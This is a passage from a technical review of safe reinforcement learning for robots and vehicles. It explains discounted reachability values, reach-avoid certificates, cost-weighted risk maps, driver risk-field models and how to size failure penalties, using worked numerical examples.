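For the stationary robot, the only solution is now V = 5. The update is now a *contraction*, which means that each round multiplies the largest difference between any two sets of guesses by at most γ, so all guesses converge to the same answer. With γ = 0.9, the guess of −100 is within about 1 of the right value after 44 rounds. Fisac and colleagues checked the safe sets they learned against analytic and numerical solutions, then applied the method to simulated systems with up to 18 state dimensions.

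The discount also changes the answer. Suppose a car is sliding on ice towards a wall and the driver cannot change its motion. Its margin is 30, 20 and 10 metres at successive steps, then stays at −5. The true value is −5 at every step.

| Margin now | True value | Value with γ = 0.9 | Value with γ = 0.99 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | −5 | 1.97 | −4.26 |
| 20 | −5 | −1.15 | −4.60 |
| 10 | −5 | −3.50 | −4.85 |
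| −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 |

With γ = 0.9, the discounted value three steps before the crash is positive, which marks a doomed car as safe. A discount factor closer to 1 removes the mistake here but weakens the contraction. *Contract2Reach* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) quotes a standard worst-case bound for approximate calculations of this type. If each round introduces an error of δ in the values, the resulting policy can be worse than the best one by as much as 180δ when γ is 0.9 and 19,800δ when it is 0.99.

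A common compromise is to raise γ gradually during training. Two newer methods try to avoid the trade-off. In *λ-Reachability*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) have the learner look a random number of steps ahead, take the worst margin it observes, and use its own estimate for the final state only some of the time. Separate parameters then control stability and accuracy. They report better safe-set boundaries and margins on simulated and real humanoid robots than with the discounted equation. Lee and colleagues restore the fixed horizon and solve backwards, one time slice at a time. Each update mixes the slice being solved with the later slice, which is already known. Because the unknown slice has a weight below 1, the update is a contraction without a discount.

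### Horizons and discounted probabilities

Reach probabilities raise the same problem. Many algorithms require a discount factor γ below 1. If we apply one to the walker's equation, the result is the average of γ^T, where T is the number of moves until the fall and a run without a fall counts as zero. In a system without randomness, the result is γ^T itself, and Massiani and colleagues use the fact that this is zero exactly when the controller never fails. The discounted value can therefore be used to test whether failure is possible, but it can be far below the true probability of failure.

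For the walker that steers towards the drop, with γ = 0.9, we solve x = 0.9(0.8 + 0.2x²) and get x ≈ 0.85:

| Steps from the drop | Steering away | Steering towards | Steering towards, γ = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.063 | 1 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.000001 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 20 | practically 0 | 1 | 0.04 |

A walker that starts twenty steps from failure and is certain to fall has a discounted figure of 0.04. A walker that starts one step from failure and steers away has a discounted figure of 0.21, although it survives three times in four. Sorting states and policies by the discounted figure would therefore rank the second walker as more likely to fall than the first. Raising γ to 0.99 lifts the first walker's figure to 0.72, still well short of its actual probability of falling, which is 1.

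The discounted figure is exactly right when the discount factor is the probability that the episode continues, which is how Chen and colleagues interpret it. If the walker's outing has a 10 per cent chance of ending harmlessly before each move, then its true probability of falling before it goes home is 0.04. This may fairly describe a robot whose shift can end at any moment, but designers more often choose γ to make training stable.

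A fixed horizon is easier to interpret. Starting ten steps from the drop, the walker that steers towards it falls within 10 moves with probability 0.11 and within 20 moves with probability 0.82. These figures are also below 1, but readers can tell that they exclude later falls. The calculation is larger, because the probability now depends on the number of moves left as well as on the state.

### Reaching the goal without failing

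A robot that never moves from a safe tile has zero probability of reaching failure, but it also never reaches its goal. The *reach-avoid probability* is the probability that the agent reaches its goal without entering a failure state on the way. It is calculated with the same equation as before, except that the value is 1 at the goal and 0 in a failure state. Every other state's value is still the average over its next states.

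Discounting is much less dangerous here because it underestimates the probability of success, which is the safer error. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) builds on this. It defines a *reach-avoid probability certificate* as any function whose value at a state is never greater than the true reach-avoid probability there. If the certificate is at least 0.9 at some state, the agent succeeds from that state at least nine times in ten. The discounted reach-avoid equation yields such a function.

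It has two weaknesses. It penalises long routes, since a success after T steps counts only as γ^T, and a learning agent gets no signal from it until it happens to reach the goal. To address the lack of signal, Pan and colleagues use a recursion with two extra functions:

V(x) = max { h(x), min { g(x), γ × average of V(x′) } }

The function h is M in failure states and −M elsewhere, where M is a positive constant. The function g is −M at the goal and positive everywhere else, and the designer can vary it across the other states to give the agent some feedback before it reaches the goal. Wherever V is negative, the reach-avoid probability is provably at least −V/M.

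With γ = 0.9, the robot's two routes from the starting tile come out as follows:

| Route | True reach-avoid probability | Discounted certificate | Certificate −V/M |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Follow the edge | 0.774 | 0.457 | 0.288 |
| Go inland | 0.950 | 0.454 | 0.409 |

Every certificate is valid but far too low. The plain discounted version even gives the edge route a slightly higher value, because it is two moves shorter. A designer who required a certified value of at least 0.5 would reject both routes, even though one of them succeeds 95% of the time.

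Pan and colleagues correct for this by dividing by a *compensation factor*, the average of γ^T over successful runs. For the inland route the factor is 0.9⁷ = 0.478, and dividing 0.454 by 0.478 gives back 0.95. In training, the algorithm has to estimate the factor from successful runs. It also applies the factor to V, where the correction is only approximate, so the corrected figure is no longer a certificate, as Pan and colleagues acknowledge.

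They trained agents with the corrected figure on four simulated tasks, two of which had random noise in the agent's actions. With the threshold set at 0.5, the agents reached their goals in 78 to 94 per cent of runs, compared with 32 to 47 per cent using the plain discounted equation and the same correction. So the extra functions help the agent learn. But the theorem does not guarantee these measured success rates, because the algorithm optimises the corrected figure.

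### The cost of many dimensions

These equations are easy to solve for a short path or a tiled floor. A common model of a drone, however, uses 13 numbers to describe its position, orientation, velocity and rates of rotation. If a solver divides the range of each number into 31 intervals, it must compute values for 31¹³ cells, or about 2 × 10¹⁹. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, whether the solver is computing reach probabilities or Hamilton-Jacobi values. Ganai and colleagues put the practical limit for grid methods at six dimensions.

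Below that limit, the calculation has become fast. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, compute a standard three-dimensional tube in 9 milliseconds on one workstation graphics card, and a four-dimensional tube with nearly a million cells in 16 milliseconds. Such calculations typically took minutes to hours, so engineers did them once in advance and stored the result. A robot that can redo them many times a second can update its tube when the wind changes or a new obstacle appears. Even at this rate per cell, however, the drone's 13-dimensional grid would take about 13,000 years.

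For larger systems, researchers replace the grid with a neural network that approximates V. Feng and colleagues tested theirs on two systems, with 40 and 80 dimensions, whose structure allows an exact solution for comparison. In both, the network marked about 2 per cent of the unsafe states as safe. On a 13-dimensional drone that had to fly through a gate, it classed 3.7 per cent of all states as safe. A statistical test could certify, with very high confidence, that nearly all of that region met a standard of at most one violation in a hundred. This is a probabilistic guarantee rather than the worst-case guarantee that motivates Hamilton-Jacobi reachability.

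Some methods bias the remaining errors in the safer direction. *ConDR* (2026) trains its network towards a tube larger than the true one, because a neural network recovers the exact tube only if its error is zero everywhere. Lee and colleagues calculate two estimates of V and keep the lower, so a state counts as safe only if both estimates classify it as safe.

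## Combining cost and probability into a risk map

When all failures are equally bad and each one ends the run, a state's risk is the failure cost multiplied by the probability of reaching a failure from that state. A more general formula is necessary if an agent can enter a failure state repeatedly, or if some failures are worse than others. The risk of a starting state is then the sum, over every other state, of the expected number of visits multiplied by the cost of each visit.

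### Visits multiplied by costs

Let P be the table of transition probabilities under a fixed policy, with a row for each current state and a column for each next state. Let c be the list of costs, one per state, which the agent pays for every step it spends in that state. The list v of map entries is then

v = (I − γP)⁻¹ c

where γ is the discount factor and I is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The inverse equals the sum I + γP + γ²P² + …, and this sum counts visits. The entry of Pᵗ in row s and column x is the probability that an agent starting in s is in x after t steps. Adding these entries over all t gives the expected number of visits to x, with a visit at step t counting as γᵗ.

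This example uses the last two edge tiles on the robot's route to the charger. Tile 1 is next to the charger, and tile 2 is two moves from it. A fall costs 1,000, and we don't discount future costs. The charger ends the run at no cost, so we can leave it out.

| Start | Visits to tile 2 | Visits to tile 1 | Visits to the drop | Map entry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tile 2 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.0975 | 97.5 |
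| Tile 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 50 |
| Drop | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1,000 |

The robot can visit the drop only once, so the expected number of visits to it equals the reach probability, and the map entries match the earlier ones. Suppose wet varnish on tile 1 adds a cost of 10 to each step there. Tile 2's entry rises by 0.95 × 10 to 107, and tile 1's rises to 60. The expected visit counts stay the same, so a designer who changes only the costs can reuse them as long as the robot follows the same policy.

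Without a discount, the inverse exists only if every run is certain to end. A robot that could stay on the varnish forever would accumulate an unlimited total cost. A discount factor of 0.99 caps the discounted count at 100 visits.

The inverse has an entry for every pair of states, so programs usually solve the equivalent equation v = c + γPv instead, often by the same round-by-round calculation that gives reach probabilities.

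### Hazards of unequal severity

Suppose a corridor six paces long has a stairwell at one end and a low step at the other. A fall down the stairwell costs 1,000, a bump down the low step costs 10, and either ends the run. Like the walker near the drop, the robot moves one pace away from the stairwell with probability 0.8 and one pace closer with probability 0.2.

| Paces from the stairwell | Probability of ending in the stairwell | Probability of ending at the low step | Map entry |
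| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.750 | 257 |
| 2 | 0.062 | 0.938 | 72 |
| 3 | 0.015 | 0.985 | 25 |
| 4 | 0.004 | 0.996 | 14 |
| 5 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 11 |

The robot is certain to go over one edge or the other, so a map of reach probability alone would show 1 at every position and give no reason to prefer the low step. With the costs included, the map's values decrease steeply with distance from the stairwell.

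The formula works with averages, so a bump that is certain to happen and costs 10 gets the same entry as a 1 per cent chance of a fall costing 1,000. A designer who thinks the rare fall is worse needs to either assign it a higher cost or use a measure that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes.

### What sets the height and the width

For the walker on the long path with a single drop, the reach probability is 0.25^d at d steps from the drop, so the map entry is C × 0.25^d, where C is the failure cost. Multiplying C by ten multiplies every entry by ten. But it does little to the distance at which the map becomes negligible. If we call an entry below 1 negligible, the map's width is

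d = ln C / ln(p/q)

where p is the probability of moving away from the drop and q the probability of moving closer.

| Probability of a slip (q) | Width for C = 100 | Width for C = 1,000 | Width for C = 10,000 | Added by each tenfold rise in C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 4.2 | 1.05 |
| 0.2 | 3.3 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 1.66 |
| 0.4 | 11.4 | 17.0 | 22.7 | 5.68 |

If the walker never slips, the map is C at the drop and zero everywhere else, no matter how large C is. If each move is equally likely to go either way, the walker eventually falls however far from the drop it starts, so the map is C everywhere.

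With a slip probability of 0.2, doubling the cost widens the map by only half a step. To double the width from 5 steps to 10, the designer would have to raise the cost from 1,000 to about a million. Doubling the slip probability to 0.4 has a far larger effect, widening the map from 3.3 steps to 11.4 at a cost of 100. Reaching that width at the original slip probability would require a cost of about 7 million. For a system like this one, measuring how often the agent slips is more useful than refining the cost.

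Discounting narrows the map, especially where slips are common and falls tend to come late. With γ = 0.9 and a cost of 1,000, the width shrinks from 5.0 to 4.5 steps when the slip probability is 0.2, and from 17.0 to 9.7 steps when it is 0.4.

None of this applies to a cost that a designer sets by hand as a function of distance from a hazard. Such a cost can have any width because it isn't calculated from the agent's chance of slipping.

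### Solving the map and the policy together

These calculations hold the policy fixed. An agent that takes failure costs into account may change its policy when a cost changes, and then the visit counts change too.

A robot is on tile 2 of the floor, with γ = 0.9 and a reward of 100 for reaching the charger. If a fall costs 250, the best policy is to go straight along the edge, where the probability of a fall is 0.0975 and the expected failure cost is 24. If a fall costs 300, the best policy is to go inland, where the probability is 0.05 and the expected failure cost is 15. The higher cost per fall lowers the map entry because it changes the best policy. A designer who updated the cost but kept the old visit counts would have predicted 29.

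The usual remedy is for the designer's program to calculate the map for the current policy, find the best policy given that map and the rewards, and repeat both steps until neither the map nor the policy changes.

A related mistake is to add up the finished map's entries along a route, when each entry already includes the expected cost of later falls. With a fall costing 1,000, the five entries along the edge route add up to 702, but the route's expected cost is the first entry, 226. A planner that uses the total will take detours that the risk doesn't justify.

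### Severity in physical units

The costs so far were chosen by hand. *A Novel Occupancy Mapping Framework for Risk-Aware Path Planning in Unstructured Environments* (Laconte, Kasmi and colleagues, 2020) instead calculates the cost of a collision from the robot's mass and speed.

The collision probability must be corrected before it is combined with cost, because it can depend on the size of the map's cells. Many robots divide their surroundings into cells and store the probability that each is occupied. If every cell has a probability of 0.1 and a path crosses two cells, the chance of a collision is 0.19. If the designer halves the cell size and each cell still has a probability of 0.1, the same path crosses four cells and the chance rises to 0.34, although nothing in the surroundings has changed.

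Their map, the Lambda Field, instead stores a collision rate λ per square metre for each cell. The robot estimates this rate from how often its laser beams hit something in the cell and how often they pass through. The probability of at least one collision on a path is 1 − exp(−Λ), where Λ is the sum of rate times area over the cells the path crosses. Splitting a cell in two leaves Λ, and therefore this probability, unchanged.

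The expected cost of a path is

Σ Kᵢ rᵢ

where Kᵢ is the probability that the first collision happens in cell i, and rᵢ is the cost of a collision there. Kᵢ plays the part of the visit count for a failure that ends the run. For rᵢ, Laconte and colleagues use the momentum the robot would lose, which they call the force of collision. Their 50-kilogram robot had a top speed of 0.5 metres per second, so a head-on collision with a wall at that speed costs 25 kg·m/s.

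The severity factor matters most in tall grass. The laser detects the grass as an obstacle and a collision with it is almost certain, so a planner that considers only the probability of collision would never enter it. Laconte and colleagues assumed that a patch of grass had a 95 per cent chance of having no mass and a 5 per cent chance of hiding something immovable, such as a rock. When they allowed no risk, the robot went around the grass. With an allowed expected loss of 0.1 kg·m/s, it drove through slowly and stopped once before a denser patch. It crossed at full speed when the planner assumed that the grass hid nothing.

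The agent slows down because the limit applies to the product of cost and probability. A limit of 0.1 kg·m/s permits a 0.4 per cent chance of hitting a wall at top speed, but a 4 per cent chance at a tenth of that speed.

In one trial, the expected cost fell outside the range the robot had calculated from the uncertainty in the collision rates. Lower collision rates gave a higher expected cost because they made the robot less likely to be stopped in the grass and more likely to reach an area beyond it where a collision would be more severe. This can happen whenever a mild hazard can end the run before the robot reaches a severe one, so a designer can't assume that overestimating every collision probability makes the map cautious.

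The experiments demonstrate these behaviours on one slow robot, but they don't show how often it would have hit a real rock. The 5 per cent figure for hidden rocks was an assumption.

A planner can also carry the name without the severity factor. Puphal, Flade and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Based Risk Model for Improved Driver Support in Interactive Driving Scenarios*, describe a driving planner called Risk Maps. It represents the future position of each vehicle as a bell-shaped probability distribution that spreads out over time, and takes the overlap of two distributions as the collision probability at that moment. It adds up these probabilities over the next eight seconds, giving less weight to later ones, to get a risk R. It does this for a range of target speeds and picks the one with the lowest value of

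R − U + O

where U measures progress towards the destination and O the discomfort of changing speed. R contains no term for the harm a collision would do.

Puphal and colleagues adapt the model to three types of driver by changing two numbers. The first scales the assumed uncertainty about where the vehicles will be, and is 1 for a defensive driver, 0.5 for a normal one and 0.04 for a confident one. The second multiplies the resulting warning signal by 10, 1 or 0.1 respectively. The second number changes only the height of the risk curve, but the first changes both its width and its height, because a wider bell curve has a lower peak. More uncertainty therefore raises the calculated risk from distant vehicles but lowers it for one that is about to collide.

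In simulations, the adapted model warned drivers earlier on average and with fewer errors than a version that ignored the driver. The simulations assumed that the car could tell what its driver had noticed.

### The Driver's Risk Field

Kolekar and colleagues wanted one model to reproduce human driving in many situations. Their Driver's Risk Field is the layer of the driver model that represents where the driver believes the car may soon be. For a point s metres ahead along the car's predicted path and y metres to the side of it, the field's value is

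p(s − ut)² exp(−y²/2σ²)

where u is the car's speed, t is a look-ahead time and p is a constant. The formula applies up to the look-ahead distance ut, where the field reaches zero. The width σ starts at a quarter of the car's width and grows with distance ahead. It also grows with the steering angle, more on the outside of the curve than on the inside, because people steer less precisely when they steer harder.

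With the fitted values of t = 3.5 seconds and p = 0.0064, the field of a car travelling at 20 metres per second reaches 70 metres ahead and has a height of 31 at the car. At half the speed, the field reaches half as far and has a quarter of the height. Values above 1 can't be probabilities, so the total is meaningful only relative to the driver's threshold.

The field's shape comes from an earlier simulator experiment described in *Quantifying the Individual Differences of Driver' Risk Perception* (2022). Eight drivers each met obstacles at 77 positions, only seven of which were in the car's way, four times per position. The experimenters recorded the drivers' steering and spoken risk ratings.

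In the driving model, another car has a cost of 2,500 and leaving the road has a cost of 500. The threshold for total risk is 3,000 for normal driving and 5,200 for fast driving. When the risk exceeds the threshold, the simulated driver turns the wheel just enough to bring the risk back down, and slows if steering isn't enough.

Kolekar and colleagues ran the model in seven scenarios and compared it with published studies of human drivers:

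- In curves, it cut the corner less and drove faster as the radius increased.
- In wider lanes, it drove faster and wandered more.
- When a parked car stuck out into the lane, it moved away and slowed.
- With parked cars along one side of the road, it moved to the other side, and with cars along both sides it slowed.
- Behind another car, it kept an almost constant time gap at different speeds.
- When overtaking, it covered more distance if the other car was faster.
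- When it met oncoming traffic, it moved aside and slowed.

The human studies showed the same trends, except that their results were mixed on whether drivers slow for oncoming traffic. This is good evidence that a single rule can produce many familiar habits, but the comparison covered only the direction of each effect, not its size. For example, the model kept a longer gap to the car in front than the average driver. Its parameters came from one 25-year-old man driving in a simulator.

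The model also didn't return fully to its own lane after overtaking, because it stopped steering as soon as the risk was below the threshold. Kolekar and colleagues expect that it would speed up at a junction, where there is more open road, because its cost layer includes only physical objects and not traffic that might appear. They suggest adding costs for such places.

Another gap is that a car has a cost of 2,500 whatever its speed. *Fusing Driver Perceived and Physical Risk for Safety Critical Scenario Screening* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces this constant with a cost based on kinetic energy, using both the other vehicle's speed and the difference between the two speeds. However, it takes the logarithm of the energy, which shrinks the differences. For a 1,500-kilogram car, doubling the speed from 10 to 20 metres per second quadruples the energy but raises the corresponding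 term by only 12 per cent.

Xiong and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the resulting risk scores, so that it could search large collections of traffic recordings for dangerous scenes. On recordings from busy junctions, it ranked a hazardous scene above a harmless one about 79 per cent of the time, and did about 9 per cent better than an earlier measure of potential damage. Because they also changed the shape of the field, the improvement can't be credited to the new severity term alone.

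### Comparing the product with human judgement

He, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of such models against people's own ratings, in *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings*. They showed 2,164 people short simulated videos of motorway incidents, seen from an automated car, and asked them to rate the most dangerous moment in each from 0 to 10. From 141,628 ratings, they estimated how perceived risk rose and fell during each of 105 incidents.

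They then fitted three models to some of the incidents and tested them on the rest. The typical error was 2.12 points for the Driver's Risk Field, 0.51 for a neural network, and 1.62 for the model in *A new computational perceived risk model for automated vehicles* (2023), which scores how hard a potential collision would be to avoid.

The Driver's Risk Field did better at predicting when risk would rise and fall. In the 27 incidents where a car merged in front and then braked hard, its correlation with the estimated ratings was between 0.68 and 0.91. In all 78 incidents that involved merging or changing lanes, it correlated better with the ratings than the collision-avoidance model did, although its errors were larger. It was less reliable in the 27 incidents where the car in front only braked, and in four of them its correlation was negative. So the product of cost and probability often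 captured how perceived risk changed over time but gave the wrong level.

This doesn't show that people reject multiplying probability by severity. The neural network had about a million adjustable parameters, while He and colleagues adjusted only four in the Driver's Risk Field, plus an overall scale. Its errors could come from the shape of the field or from the costs. It was also designed for a person at the wheel, but the raters watched a screen and had no control over the car.

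Some findings suggest that a fixed formula doesn't capture everything that affects perceived risk. The neural network's predictions depended more on closing speed and the braking needed to avoid a collision when perceived risk was rising, and more on the car's speed and the space around it when perceived risk was falling. He and colleagues add that passengers may also respond to a lack of control and to dread of rare, severe accidents, which the study didn't measure.

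In research on risk perception outside driving, *Question Order Effects in Multidimensional Risk Perception Measurement* explains that some psychological theories treat people's judgements of severity and probability as separate from feelings such as fear. If those theories are right, a person could accept the estimates of severity and probability and still want to stay farther from a hazard than the product of the two implies.

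Gender, age and driving experience also significantly affect perceived risk, according to *Research on a Driver's Perceived Risk Prediction Model Considering Traffic Scene Interaction* (2025). Kolekar and colleagues can represent these differences between drivers by changing the field or the threshold, while keeping the same costs for everyone.

A poor match with human ratings isn't evidence that a map's risk estimates are wrong. He and colleagues did not compare perceived risk with actual risk, and *Predicting Driver's Perceived Risk* (2025) recommends assessing both because they can diverge. The relevant test of a map meant to prevent collisions is how often collisions happen. Ratings matter when the aim is for passengers to feel safe, which might require a car to keep a wider gap than its collision risk does.

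## Choosing the size of the failure penalty

A robot incurs a penalty of 1 for every step it takes and has two routes to its charger. The short route takes ten steps, each with a 1 per cent chance of a failure that ends the run. The long route takes fourteen steps and has no risk of failure. The designer wants to know how large the failure penalty must be for the robot to take the long route.

The robot survives the short route with probability 0.99¹⁰ = 0.9044, so its reach probability is 0.0956. It takes slightly fewer than ten steps on average, because a run that fails early has no further steps to pay for:

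1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99⁹ = 9.56

With a failure penalty of P, the short route therefore costs 9.56 + 0.0956P on average, while the long route always costs 14. The two costs are equal when P = (14 − 9.56)/0.0956 ≈ 46. If the chance of failure is only 0.1 per cent per step, the reach probability falls to 0.00996, the average number of steps rises to 9.96, and the break-even penalty is about 406.

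The less dangerous route needs the larger penalty because avoiding it still takes the robot four extra steps, and those steps now remove only about a tenth as much risk.

Whether the designer should raise the penalty depends on what the penalty is for. If a failure does as much harm as 100 wasted steps, 100 is the right penalty in both cases, and the robot should take the long route when the risk is 1 per cent per step and the short route when it is 0.1 per cent. If the designer instead wants the robot to avoid failure wherever it can, the penalty has to exceed the break-even value of every choice the robot might face, even if that is more than the harm a failure does.

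A failure that ends the run also ends the step costs. In this example the effect is small, since the break-even penalty would be 42 instead of 46 if the robot always incurred the cost of all ten steps. But if the robot can also fail on purpose with its first step, the total cost of doing so is 1 + P, which is lower than that of either route whenever P is below about 9.5. With a penalty of 5, for example, the robot's best choice would be to fail immediately.

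In preliminary runs for *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), a simulated robot arm had to reach a goal among pillars. When a collision ended the episode and the reward had no extra term to keep the arm away from the pillars, training collapsed to a policy that collided every time. This may have happened because the reward penalized the arm for each step and for its distance from the goal, so an early collision would have spared it later penalties. The paper treats the collapse as a failure to learn and does not test this explanation. Its main experiments let the arm pass through the pillars and penalize it for each step inside one.

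### A finite threshold when nothing is random

In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani and colleagues ask when a penalty is large enough to keep an agent out of the failure set. They consider systems without randomness, in which the agent receives the penalty once, when it enters the failure set.

From any state in the viability kernel, the agent can avoid the penalty forever. From any state outside it, the agent will eventually incur the penalty, whatever it does. Raising the penalty therefore lowers the value of every unviable state without limit, but doesn't affect the reward the agent can collect by staying in the kernel. Once the best unviable state has a lower value than the worst viable one, no optimal policy leaves the kernel. (In discrete time, the comparison also includes the reward for the step that crosses the boundary.) Raising the penalty further doesn't change the optimal behaviour.

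The threshold is finite if failure always follows within some time T of leaving the kernel. Let R be the highest reward per unit of time in any unviable state, V the lowest value of any viable state under the best safe policy, and τ the agent's time horizon. The horizon is related to the discount factor by γ = e^(−1/τ), so a discount factor of 0.99 gives a horizon of about 100 steps and 0.9 gives 9.5. An unviable state is then worth at most

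Rτ(1 − e^(−T/τ)) − P e^(−T/τ)

The first term is the most the agent can collect before it fails, and the second is the penalty after the longest possible delay. Requiring this to be less than V gives

P > (Rτ − V) e^(T/τ) − Rτ

The sufficient penalty grows exponentially with the time to failure divided by the horizon. An agent with a short horizon discounts the penalty so heavily that only a very large one affects its decision.

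Massiani and colleagues illustrate this with a robot on a shelf. It loses 1 per second until it reaches the far end, which takes five seconds from the ledge. If it drives off the ledge, it earns 1 per second until it hits the ground and breaks. The reward is deliberately perverse, so that only the penalty can keep the robot on the shelf. Their formula gives these thresholds for a horizon of one second:

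| Duration of the fall | Smallest sufficient penalty |
| --- | --- |
| 1 second | 4.4 |
| 2 seconds | 13.7 |
| 5 seconds | 295 |
| 10 seconds | 43,900 |

With a horizon of ten seconds, the ten-second fall requires a penalty of only 28. But a longer horizon can also raise the required penalty. For the one-second fall, it rises from 4.4 to 5.9 when the horizon goes from one second to 100, because the robot gives full weight to the cost of crossing the shelf.

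The designer can also shorten the delay. When one unviable state leads to another, Massiani and colleagues advise penalising the first. If the robot receives the penalty at the ledge and the run ends there, a penalty of 1 is enough, however long the fall would have lasted. For the car approaching a pedestrian, this would mean applying the penalty when the car can no longer stop in time, instead of at the collision. The designer must then know where that point is, because a boundary drawn too early would penalise states from which the car could still have stopped.

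The reward for the task matters as much as the delay. Their second example is a simulated satellite that can fire a thruster towards or away from a planet. It fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range, and it should come to rest at a certain distance. They computed the smallest sufficient penalty for three rewards, with a discount factor of 0.6:

- If the satellite earns 1 for being at rest at the right distance and nothing otherwise, any positive penalty is enough. A satellite in that position can stay there, so a doomed one never earns the reward.
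- If it earns 1 whenever it is near the right distance, whatever its speed, the penalty must be 111. A satellite that is moving too fast to save itself can still collect rewards as it passes.
- If it pays for high speed and for using its thruster, the penalty must be 136, because saving the satellite can cost more than letting it fail.

Designers often use rewards like the second and third because they give a learning agent more frequent feedback. A penalty of 111 is less excessive than it looks, because discounting reduces it to only 1.9 when it is eight steps away. With the same discount factor, a reward of 1 per step adds up to at most 2.5.

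Adding rewards inside the viability kernel or costs outside it never raises the threshold and may lower it. If the task reward is zero everywhere, the value function is a discounted risk map with its sign reversed, and any positive penalty is enough.

These results concern an agent that finds an exactly optimal policy. *Viability of Future Actions*, by Massiani and colleagues, shows that a large penalty gives only approximate safety if training also rewards the agent for acting randomly.

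### Calculating a penalty from the range of rewards

Setting the threshold for the shelf requires knowing the value of the worst viable state, which a designer rarely does. Thomas and colleagues derive a penalty from simpler quantities: the lowest and highest possible rewards per step, r_min and r_max, and the number of steps H within which an agent in an irrecoverable state must fail.

In their model, an agent that fails pays C at every step from then on, forever. Suppose it takes an action that makes failure unavoidable. At best, it earns r_max for H steps before the charges begin, for a discounted total of

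[r_max(1 − γᴴ) − Cγᴴ]/(1 − γ)

If it takes a safe action instead, it can stay safe forever, and at worst it earns r_min at every step, for a total of r_min/(1 − γ). The safe action is certain to be better if the first total is less than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − γ and rearranging gives

C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

For rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is 1/γᴴ − 1. As with PAINT, the charge per step is equivalent to a single penalty on entry, here C/(1 − γ):

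| Discount factor | Steps to failure (H) | Bound per step | Equivalent single penalty | Largest possible total reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 10 | 0.11 | 11 | 100 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 0.65 | 65 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.87 | 19 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 193 | 1,930 | 10 |

A penalty figure like 0.11 means little unless the reader knows when the penalty is applied. A programmer who applied 0.11 only once, on entry to the failure set, would be using about a hundredth of the required penalty.

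The bound also depends on where zero falls on the reward scale. Shifting the rewards from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 doesn't change how policies that never fail rank against each other, but with γ = 0.99 and H = 10, it raises the required penalty from 0.11 to 1.11 per step. The extra 1 offsets the negative rewards that the agent avoids by failing.

Eisele and colleagues train their safety filter with a reward of 1 for each safe step and a single penalty of 1/(1 − γ) for failure, which ends the episode. The penalty equals the largest discounted total reward the agent could have received, so all values lie between −1/(1 − γ) and 1/(1 − γ). If the penalty were used instead with a task reward that varies between 0 and 1, it would be large enough by Thomas and colleagues' bound when failure follows within 68 steps at a discount factor of 0.99, but only within 6 steps at 0.9.

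Thomas and colleagues extend their result to an agent that has to learn how the system moves. The learned model returns a set of possible next states, and the agent plans for the worst one. If the set always includes the true next state, the agent never overestimates an action's value. Whenever at least one action has an estimated value of r_min/(1 − γ) or more, the action with the highest estimate is safe. In unfamiliar states, the set may be so large that no action reaches this threshold.

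Their practical algorithm, Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization (SMBPO), trains several neural networks to predict the next state. It uses them to simulate ten steps ahead from states the agent has visited, and recalculates C from the rewards seen so far. It averages over the networks' predictions instead of assuming the worst, so the guarantee does not cover the algorithm they tested. They chose averaging because assuming the worst made the agent too cautious and limited its exploration.

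The tests used four simulated robots: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged "cheetah", a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. Each earned a reward for moving forward. The cheetah failed if its head touched the ground, and the others failed if they fell over. SMBPO matched or exceeded the rewards of four earlier safe-learning methods, with far fewer failures.

That comparison is weak evidence about the effect of penalties, because the earlier methods learned without a model of the robot. A better test is the same algorithm with C set to zero, which learned about as quickly but failed more often. Thomas and colleagues also tried several fixed values of C. Larger values substantially reduced failures, but the robot learned to earn rewards more slowly.

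### The Minmax penalty

*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) looks for a penalty that works even when actions have random outcomes. It considers runs that end at either a safe goal or a failure state, with no discounting. A policy counts as safe if its probability of reaching failure is as low as possible from every state, so a safe policy may still fail sometimes.

Their *Minmax penalty* depends on two properties of the environment. The *diameter* D is the largest expected number of steps before a run ends, over all starting states and all policies that are certain to end it. The *controllability* K (they call it C) measures how much the choice of policy affects the probability of ending safely. To calculate it, they take the largest difference between two policies over all starting states, then the smallest such figure over all pairs of policies. Taken literally, this is zero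 whenever two different policies are equally safe, so the definition makes sense only for pairs whose risks differ. If R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest rewards, the penalty is

(R_max − R_min) × D/K

or −R_min if that is larger. The reasoning resembles the break-even calculation for the two routes. The numerator is the most that a risky policy could gain in reward, and K is the least that it could add to the probability of failure.

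For the robot with the two routes, the rewards lie between −1 and 0, the diameter is 14 and the controllability is 0.0956. The Minmax penalty is therefore 14/0.0956 ≈ 146, which is sufficient but about three times the break-even penalty of 46 for this reward.

The 2023 paper makes the stronger claim, in its main theorem, that any penalty smaller than this one makes the optimal policy unsafe, whatever the task's rewards are. The break-even figure contradicts this, since the robot takes the safe route with a penalty of 50. So does a task with a reward of 1 for reaching the charger and 0 for everything else. Without discounting, the value of a policy is then its probability of reaching the charger, so the robot chooses the long route, which always succeeds, over the short one, which succeeds 90 per cent of the time. It needs no penalty to do this, yet the formula still gives 146. The proof has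 a sign error where it replaces a difference between two failure probabilities, which cannot be positive at that point, with a positive number.

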